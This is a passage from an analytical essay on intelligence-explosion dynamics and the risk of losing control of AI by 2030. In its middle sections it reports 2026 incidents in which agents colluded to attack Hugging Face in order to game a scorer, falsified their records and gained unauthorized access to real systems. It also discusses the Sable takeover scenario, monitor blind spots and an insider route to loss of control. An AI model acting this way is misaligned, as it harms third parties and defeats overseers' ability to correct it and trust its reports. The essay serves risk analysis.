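### Whether chips, data or people would hold it back

The equation includes only research labor. Its most important omission is probably computing power, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

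Chan and colleagues cite an August 2025 paper by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, whose answer depends on how large experiments must be. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the biggest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot cause an explosion. More efficient algorithms don't solve this problem, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs but make the biggest training runs more powerful by the same factor, so the experiments have to grow too.

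Nobody knows whether experiments must grow in this way. Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and millions of artificial researchers might learn to do this much better. They might also think more about each experiment and waste fewer of them. But small experiments may reveal little about methods that work only at a large scale, such as the Transformer. AI companies could do a lot to settle the question by publishing how their own experiments have grown.

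Data would limit some abilities more than others. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly escaped this limit by letting models make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. The same method suits AI research, since an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs better. Biology often requires physical experiments, which are slower and more expensive. An explosion could therefore produce systems extremely good at AI research but much less capable in other fields.

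Some tasks might still need people. If people had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, and no other work could go on in the meantime, the whole process could never become more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI did the rest. If they had to do a hundredth, the limit would be 100 times. A theoretical study by Tom Davidson and colleagues found that sufficiently fast automation could in principle overcome this bottleneck, but it considered automation of both software and hardware research. There are no good data on which tasks would still need people.

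These limits can go unnoticed for a long time. A company may have enough chips and managers to double its pace but too few of both to go ten times as fast. So the lack of a visible bottleneck today is weak evidence that none would appear in the later stages of an explosion.

### How long each trip around the loop takes

Taken literally, the accelerating example reaches infinite software quality about 19 months after full automation, less than two months after the pace of progress passes ten times today's. Nobody expects this to happen. The result is infinite because, in the equation, every tiny improvement instantly helps with the next one.

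In practice, a company has to devise an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before the loop can begin again. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and argues that earlier models did not adequately account for it. He uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which artificial researchers take over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the researchers then run twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The third takes six months, and all later doublings happen within four years of the start.

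If no generation can take less than three months, the doublings speed up until they reach that limit and then arrive four times a year. Computers would still get 16 times as fast every year, but their speed would never become infinite.

Ord proves more generally that growth can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, and the improvements add up without limit. If the generation time has any minimum, which Ord thinks is very likely, growth can't become infinite by any date, however large each improvement is. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while, which he considers much more plausible than growth toward infinity.

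(Ord also uses the letter *r*, but defines it as 1 + λ − β. Both versions are above 1 in exactly the same cases.)

The ninth doubling in Chan and colleagues' example takes about two weeks, while large training runs can now take three months or more. To keep up that pace, a company would have to make its software 64 times better with every three-month run, or make most of its improvements without starting a new run. Companies can already improve a finished model with further training and better tools, and more efficient training would shorten the runs. Ord doubts that the fastest self-improvement loops would achieve much by themselves. An agent might take only seconds to rewrite the program that controls how it works, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

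He therefore expects an explosion to go through several stages. Progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls. It then settles at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally levels off when it reaches some limit. That limit might be far below the greatest intelligence that physics allows. Silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data each have limits, and a loop that began with poor raw material might stall even earlier.

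Ord also points out that when *A* stands for efficiency, the model describes a rapidly growing supply of researchers who aren't necessarily getting smarter, which makes the worked example harder to interpret. He regards this as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But he adds that even unlimited efficiency might not produce a system better than people at everything, since today's training methods work best where a computer can score the result.

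Even without an intelligence explosion, progress could be fast enough for humans to lose control by 2030. If AI made research ten times as fast and then stopped speeding it up, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

### The argument from sixty years without an explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that sixty years of evidence now count against it. He says that no system has ever improved itself in a sustained way without human help, and that attempts to build one have produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then a plateau. He adds that human researchers came up with every major design breakthrough from 2023 to 2025.

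Most of those sixty years don't test the idea, because Good's loop requires a machine that can do AI research. As recently as 2023, according to Chan and colleagues, the best systems could only complete research tasks that take a person seconds. The plateaus are better evidence against it, since they show that some loops soon stop producing gains. They fit Ord's view that a system gains little by rewriting the tools around an unchanged model, but a company that trains a new model in each cycle is running a different loop.

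El Louadi's main chart shows smooth progress from 2012 to 2025, with no sign of self-acceleration. But he used a known scaling law to calculate how much the models should have improved given the growth in training compute, rather than plotting their measured abilities. A line made this way will look smooth whenever compute grows smoothly, so it could not have revealed an acceleration that came from better algorithms.

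His second chart shows research spending rising from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. Scores on that test can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached the top. Rising costs suggest that new ideas are getting harder to find, but β already represents that effect. To establish that *r* is below 1, he would need to show that research effort has grown faster than the software has improved.

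The data in both charts stop in 2025, the year METR says the acceleration at Anthropic began. El Louadi was right that nobody had seen a self-sustaining loop when he wrote, and nobody has clearly seen one since. But his claim that the pace of progress has not changed is much harder to defend now.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman has seen the 2026 results and remains skeptical. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he accepts that AI can improve parts of the machinery by which it learns. AlphaEvolve, for instance, proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some that help train its own underlying model. He compares this partial self-improvement to attempts to create life in the laboratory, where chemists have made many of a cell's components but can't yet make them sustain one another.

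He also doubts that training toward a goal can produce new concepts. A model can learn to make fewer errors on a task someone gives it, but he asks what error a machine could have reduced to discover calculus or the theory of evolution. He expects major AI advances that need new ideas to keep coming from people.

That would limit an explosion but not necessarily prevent one. Chan and colleagues' loop can run on ordinary efficiency gains, and a company can keep some human researchers to supply any new concepts its machines lack. If Klainerman is right, the loop would probably stop at the limits of present methods. We can't tell from his argument whether those limits are low enough for people to stay in charge or well beyond human ability at AI research, hacking and persuasion.

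### How close AI companies are to a self-sustaining loop

AI already does a large part of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. An automated system has produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference, although workshops can have looser standards than the main conference. But today's models still cheat on tasks and misreport their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails at some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

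If AI did its 26% share of the work instantly and people then did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger because AI also helps people with the rest of their work, or smaller if checking the AI's work takes up their time.

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the best outside evidence of the overall effect. Over 11 weeks, its researchers examined internal test scores, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but this is uncertain, partly because different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1x to 2.9x.

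METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but could not explain why it had lasted so long. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) METR thinks that such factors probably mattered more in late 2025 and that AI has since become the main cause. Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking this properly.

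Anthropic's early warning line is the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Its public risk report in August acknowledged a considerable speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x.

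METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July may already have crossed the line, but agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, so whether the company had technically crossed its line matters less than the fact that readers of the public version could not see how close it was.

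Other evidence gives lower figures or mixed results. Zvi notes that Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's testing, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x but did not claim 2x. At OpenAI, agents' success on longer research tasks has risen quickly this year, but by Naam's reading their 80% time horizon, the length of task they can complete 80% of the time, has grown slowly. A system that still fails many short tasks will need people on hand, and their time could become the bottleneck.

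The available numbers are also hard to reconcile. In October, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Yet AI seems to have sped up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.7.

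In Chan and colleagues' equation, λ would have to be about 0.2, far below the 1.40 in their example, for a 12-fold increase in effective labor to produce only a 1.7x speedup. With λ at 1.40, that speedup would need only about 1.5 times as much labor. Either employees are greatly overestimating how much AI helps them, or something other than labor is limiting progress. Overestimation probably explains more of the gap, since the answers came from informal polls and the newest model has had little time to affect results. The gap is a good reason not to use the 12x figure in a model of an intelligence explosion.

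A twofold speedup with people still involved is also different from a self-sustaining loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which asks whether AI could keep accelerating progress if the company added no more staff or computing power. Chan and colleagues, who cite that analysis, say the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. Anthropic fails the simplest form of the test today, because its spending on computing power has been growing about fourfold a year and people still direct the research. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarizes METR's view that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training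 models.

METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role, and it found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Zvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the bottleneck finding. That finding is still a more direct observation than outsiders had before, and it makes an early slowdown less likely, but it doesn't show what would happen at five or ten times the old pace.

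Even good data from inside a company might not reveal an explosion in time. Ord shows that the speed of progress over a limited period can't show whether growth will keep accelerating, because returns can improve or worsen later. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, which hints at a short cycle, but the runs may have overlapped, and their dates don't show how much each model contributed to the next. Chan and colleagues want companies to disclose how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor, which would allow much better estimates of *r*.

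In the accelerating example, progress reaches ten times today's pace 17 months after AI starts doing all the research. Full automation could therefore come as late as about July 2029 and still bring that pace by the end of 2030. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI could complete months-long AI research projects by the middle of that year, but a company with such AI may still need people to choose the projects and judge the results. If automating those tasks took another two years, the example would not reach its tenfold pace until late 2031, and any faster progress before then would have to come from AI and people working together.

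## Would people be unable to control much more capable systems?

Even a system that did research better than any human would threaten human control only if it was misaligned or bad at following instructions, and the people and tools monitoring it failed to catch the problem in time.

Loss of control also depends on opportunity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a panel of experts published in February, names three conditions for it. Systems must be able to undermine control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they have the chance. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also counts cases in which people passively cede control or deliberately release highly autonomous systems, so loss of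 control doesn't require misalignment.

### Why ability might make control harder

The argument that misalignment grows with ability starts with training. Developers reward a model for outputs that score well, but a score captures only part of what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made models better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A model can also learn the wrong behavior from a good reward. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

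Suppose a model solves 80% of its training tasks properly and produces faulty work on the rest, while graders pass all the good work and a tenth of the faulty work. About 98% of the work that earns a reward is then good. On much harder tasks, the model might solve only 10% properly, and the graders might pass half of the faulty work. About 82% of the rewarded work would then be faulty, and training would mostly teach the model to produce work that looks correct.

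These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how fast the model improves. If it learned to solve 80% of the hard tasks, 89% of the rewarded work would be good even if graders missed half the faults. The argument therefore holds only if checking the work gets harder faster than models get better at doing it properly.

Inspecting the model itself can't make up for weak checking, because researchers often can't trace how a particular input led to a particular output. Models also regularly detect when they are being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

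The problem could compound once AI systems help to build their successors, since a flawed system might pass on its flaws through the data it writes or the training it designs. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, treats misalignment in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) as a quantity that changes continuously as AI improves AI. He finds it hard to believe that it would stay exactly constant. Over ten generations of models, misalignment would grow about sixfold if it rose 20% with each generation, and shrink by about nine tenths if it fell 20% with each.

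Barak is optimistic that developers can make misalignment shrink as ability grows, though he says this remains to be seen. He thinks it will take investment and good execution more than new discoveries. Misalignment could also rise for a while and then level off. It has several dimensions, so models could become more honest while becoming more willing to break rules to finish a task.

### The claim that superintelligence would kill everyone

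Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold the most pessimistic well-known position. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow modern AI rather than design it. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the outputs score well, but nobody chooses the resulting goals or can read them from the numbers. Training a system toward a goal, they say, produces drives that match that goal only under training conditions. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy. People later satisfied that taste by inventing sweeteners that supply no energy.

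Yudkowsky and Soares argue that almost any set of drives would give a superintelligence a use for more resources and a reason to stop people from interfering, so it could destroy humanity without hating anyone. They also think tests on weaker systems cannot settle whether an alignment method will work, because the method has to work the first time on a system that is able to defeat humanity. In their illustrative story, which Barak summarizes, an AI called Sable manipulates its own training to keep its goals and copies itself out of its developer's control. It then releases a virus, so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and physical resources.

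Yudkowsky and Soares's point about testing is hard to answer, since a system that cannot escape may behave differently from one that can. Their argument that imperfect goals would be lethal is weaker. The sweetener example shows that a drive can stop serving its original purpose, but most people who use sweeteners still eat enough to live. Yudkowsky and Soares also decline to say when superintelligence will arrive. If they are right, a superintelligence in 2029 would be fatal, but their argument is not evidence that one will arrive by then.

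Barak finds the scenario in *AI 2027* much more realistic than the Sable scenario, because it relies more on a chain of systems that grow more capable and less trustworthy than on a sudden jump. He doesn't rule it out, but he considers it less likely after the lessons of the past few years and expects warning signs if the world is on that path.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a more moderate position, treating loss of control as a risk whose likelihood is uncertain and whose harm could be extreme. Some experts it cites find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior. In February, the panel found rudimentary forms of these abilities in laboratories, but models typically failed in basic ways or researchers detected what they were doing. It concluded that AI agents could not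 yet operate on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control, or combine these abilities over long periods in the real world.

The panel's three conditions are still a good way to organize the question, but its assessment of agents' abilities soon became outdated.

### What agents did in the summer of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July is the most serious known case. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators, who work at METR and Redwood Research, studied roughly 1,300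 transcripts, including the reasoning agents wrote as they worked.

The agents were mainly trying to get a passing score. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a general way to trick the automatic scorer, and their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how that scorer worked. Roughly 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

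How the agents pursued this goal is more worrying than the goal. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. During the main phase, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on their shared message board quickly joined in. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered reporting the activity to a human, and none did.

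Agents had also falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests of ways to fool the scorer, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. A few agents showed restraint. One refused to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, after which the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it.

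The finding about deception is less certain than the counts of agents and messages. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to review them. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they cannot rule out that it misled them.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. The models mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise.

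The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and it kept going.
- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing a malicious software package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026. Its package ran on 15 real systems.
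- A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Another incident occurred later in July at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that one sequence was the clearest example AISI had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

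AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of its runs, while Anthropic found unauthorized access in about one run in 23,500. The difference suggests that the frequency of such behavior depends heavily on the opportunities a test provides. It doesn't measure how safe the models are, because AISI also counted failed attempts and had deliberately given its agents internet access.

Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, calls the incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes the Hugging Face attack as the first known case in which a company lost control of its AIs so badly that a human who did what the AIs did would have committed a serious felony. That fairly describes what happened while nobody at OpenAI was intervening. But the company could still have shut its agents down, and failed to notice in time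 that it needed to. That is a different problem from being unable to stop them, and easier to fix.

### Whether people can still follow a model's reasoning

Investigators' evidence about the agents' motives comes mostly from their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. This evidence is useful only if the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's actions. In July it probably did, since the agents showed little sign of trying to manipulate it, and at least one wrote that it might not be recorded. A system that expects researchers to read its reasoning could behave differently.

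Developers can't simply train bad reasoning away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that penalizing a model for trying to evade oversight can instead lead it to produce outputs that get past the monitoring. OpenAI has since said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. If later models are harder still, developers could lose one of their best sources of early warning while models become more capable.

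In September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. This shows that a newer model does not automatically respect its limits better, but also that OpenAI could detect the problem in testing and was willing to act on it. Shelving a public release does not remove the risk of using a model inside the company, where it might help with AI research.

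### Reasons to think control is holding

People discovered all these incidents and published detailed accounts of them. AISI contained its own within about an hour of discovery. Many of the models were running without the safeguards that protect public versions, and Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. In Anthropic's and AISI's tests, people had left the internet connection open, by mistake or on purpose, so the agents did not break out. Investigators found no agent trying to gain lasting power, and Anthropic saw no evidence that any of its models was pursuing a goal of its own.

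People were sometimes slow to discover the incidents. Anthropic didn't find its earliest one, from April, until July, and the two affected organizations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. People didn't always end the activity either. One of Anthropic's models stopped without being told to, and the public registry automatically removed the malicious package that Mythos 5 had published there. At Hugging Face, the main coordinators of the attack stopped early on 12 July, apparently because an unexpected outside process ended many of the agents' runs at once. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Wijk and colleagues add that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

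Barak offers a broader reason for confidence, which is that the misalignment of current models is "bounded". A model may cheat on a task, or break obvious rules to complete it, but it generally does not pretend to do the task while pursuing an unrelated goal. If this is right, developers can use AI systems to monitor one another, because a monitor and the model it watches won't conspire.

Three monitors that each catch 80% of violations would together miss only 0.8% if their misses were independent. But if all of them shared a blind spot covering 10% of violations, they would miss at least 10%, and adding more monitors with the same blind spot wouldn't help.

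Barak wrote this on 13 July, before the Hugging Face attack became public, so the attack is a useful test of his view. The agents' aims stayed close to their assigned tasks, as he would expect. But hundreds of agents with different tasks cooperated in something they recognized as out of bounds, and some did so even though it lowered their own scores. This makes it less safe to assume that separate AI systems won't collude. But none of these agents was assigned to monitor the others, so the attack doesn't show that a monitor would have joined in.

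Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low" in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The company has much better evidence than outsiders, but also a commercial interest in the answer. The rating applies to a model available in 2026, and a more capable successor could warrant a different rating.

AI could also help with alignment. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had fixed all ten alignment failures they were given. If AI can take on alignment research as easily as other research, an acceleration would speed up work on controlling more capable systems as well as work on building them.

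Ten successes out of ten is impressive, but the sample is small. Even if the ten were typical of all alignment failures, a true success rate as low as 74% would produce a perfect score about one time in twenty. The ten failures may also have been easier to fix than average, because somebody had already identified them. An automated researcher can test whether it has removed a known fault, but not one that nobody has noticed, and the arguments for a loss of control are mostly about unnoticed faults.

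### Barak's "hot mess"

Barak also doubts that a single AI takeover is the most likely way for things to go wrong. He considers several kinds of bad outcomes, including catastrophic misuse, loss of control, concentration of power among a few people, and a shift of power toward authoritarian countries. If AGI's arrival goes badly, he guesses it will be a "hot mess" in which many factors combine and nobody can point to one cause. He compares this to the First World War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict.

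In one version, people blame AI for large job losses, and public anger slows the construction of data centers. AI companies reserve their scarce computing power for their most lucrative customers, which increases inequality. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the US government restricts new models to AI companies' own research and national security work. China begins a secret program in response. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

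Perfectly obedient AI would not prevent most of this harm, because people make nearly all the decisions that cause it. That weakens the argument that a bad outcome requires misaligned superintelligence, but it doesn't make a bad outcome less likely overall. Barak thinks things will more likely than not go well. He says the "2030" in his title isn't literal and could just as well be 2035 or 2040.

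### From exceeding limits to losing control by 2030

The incidents establish that agents will sometimes knowingly do things their developers have not authorized. A general loss of control would require much more.

| What a general loss of control through misaligned AI would need | Evidence from the 2026 incidents | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agents knowingly exceed their limits | They did so at OpenAI and Anthropic | How often they would with all safeguards on |
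| Agents cooperate without permission | About 1,200 did at OpenAI | Whether they would for a goal unrelated to their tasks |
| Agents hide their actions from people | Clear cases were rare and weak | How well they could hide if they tried |
| Agents pursue goals that outlast their tasks | Some at OpenAI passed on their work, or set up scripts to report to the others after their own runs ended | Whether agents would keep up a shared goal for months or across new models |
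| Agents keep operating when people try to stop them | Some at Hugging Face waited or told the others when they lost access | Whether more capable agents could prevent their removal |

The incidents should change someone's mind less if they were likely to happen anyway. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is on course for a loss of control. They think such incidents had a 90% chance of happening if it is and a 60% chance if it isn't, since developers train agents hard to pass tests in either case. The incidents would then raise their estimate only to about 27%. Someone who had thought current training made such behavior very unlikely should change their mind much more.

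Evidence also conflicts on whether more capable models behave better. At Anthropic, only the newest of the three models stopped when it recognized a real target. The company considers this consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. But Mythos 5, which is newer than Opus 4.7, took most of the unsanctioned actions that AISI found, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over a similar fault.

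The most plausible route to a loss of control by 2030 probably begins inside an AI company. Agents that already write code and run experiments might keep copies of themselves running without permission, weaken the systems meant to detect them, and influence how the company trains its next models. As the company handed more of its research to the agents, people would have fewer chances to notice. This route doesn't require a sudden leap like Sable's, but the agents would have to keep a shared aim across several generations of models and avoid detection by human investigators and other AI monitors throughout. The agents in July, by contrast, left a huge written record of what they were doing.

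If AI takes over most AI research in 2027 or 2028, there would be time for this to happen before the end of 2030. Developers would also have time to restrict what agents can reach, separate monitors from the systems they watch, and repair the training that produced the behavior. Which happens first depends partly on why the Hugging Face agents acted as they did. The Decoder lists questions that METR wants investigators to answer after such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. Under their agreement with OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues' investigation covered none of these three questions.

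## Could control be lost for good while AI still runs little of the economy?

If a misaligned system slipped out of its developer's control in 2028, people would still run the power stations, factories and armies. To make the loss permanent, the system would have to take these over, or keep people from using them against it, before anyone shut it down. The main reason to doubt this could happen by 2030 is that powerful technologies have usually taken decades to spread.

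### The case that AI gains power only as fast as people adopt it

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can keep control of. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They argue that AI's effects depend on four processes that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person or company to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require companies to reorganize and lawmakers to change the rules. Fast invention doesn't remove the delays in the other three, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades.

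They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Caution about newer methods can be justified. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Old records contain that information, but in a hospital it comes too late to be useful.

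Recent figures still fit this view fairly well. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with both figures based on the same Census Bureau question. The share would be about 48% at the end of 2030 if it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, or about 59% if it followed the S-shaped curve common to new technologies. In either case, many firms would still not be using AI.

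McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in programming, where AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

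In AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor offer an explanation for gaps like this one. They divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result, and argue that AI mainly shrinks the middle part. Narayanan says in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that each part makes up about a third of a software engineer's work. If AI makes the middle part 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase) and the other two take as long as before, the whole job takes 79% as long and engineers can release about 27% more software, close to the measured 30%. The match is partly luck, because 180% is the top of a range and more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding.

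On this account, even a machine that wrote code instantly would raise output by only 50%. Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan, objected that companies designed around AI from the start might automate the deciding and delivering as well. The adoption figures don't show whether he is right, because they mostly cover older companies fitting AI into their existing ways of working.

### Who has to adopt AI first

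*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, argues that these figures describe the wrong users. It says Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious institutions, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. The group's *AI 2027* scenario depends mainly on use by AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face few rules about using their own models and adopt them immediately. In one survey, 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

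Both sides also cite surveys of doctors. The AI Futures Project mentions a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors used AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys probably counted different things, since their results differ so much. Casual use has clearly spread quickly, but neither figure shows that doctors let AI make the decision, which is the kind of use that would reduce human control.

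If the most plausible route to a loss of control by 2030 begins with agents that do research inside one AI company, then AI companies' own use of agents matters far more than how many hospitals or insurers have bought AI products by then.

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, and the attack did not require any customer to adopt anything. Connecting test agents to real systems could count as deployment, which would make the attack consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. Even so, slow adoption by the rest of the economy offers no protection against this kind of accident.

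The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes a similar concession about misuse, noting that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI, which happens slowly. That point is about human attackers, but a misaligned system wouldn't have to wait for organizations to reorganize either.

So Narayanan and Kapoor's case for safety has to rest on the separate claim that people can control AI systems without first aligning them, as they acknowledge in their guide in AI as Normal Technology. They think such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Many of the limits on what an AI system can do lie outside the system, in the permissions people give it and the resources it can reach, so it can't remove them just by improving its own design. This is a good argument for caution about permissions, but it is weaker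 as a prediction because AI companies keep giving their agents more access to get more work out of them. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed makes that exception more important than it was in 2025.

### Whether influence could disappear before growth speeds up

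Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic growth is a poor guide to the point of no return. AI's abilities would cause both faster growth and a loss of human influence, but each would happen some time after AI acquired the abilities it required. Anyone who expects the two to happen together therefore has to show that those abilities will arrive at about the same time and that the delays will be similar.

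Kokotajlo gives several reasons to think people could lose influence before AI transforms the economy. Winning at politics or war may take different skills from transforming an economy, and AI might acquire those skills earlier. Cost is also less of a barrier to gaining influence. New abilities usually appear in very expensive systems, and a system that costs a million dollars a day is too expensive to replace an office worker but could still direct a political faction from behind the scenes. Running it for a year would cost $365 million, less than 1% of what OpenAI planned to spend on computing power in 2026.

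Taking power can also be faster than transforming an economy, which requires companies to design products, build factories and overcome established competitors. Hernán Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. Regulation could widen this difference in speed by keeping AI out of most industries until it was powerful enough to get around the rules.

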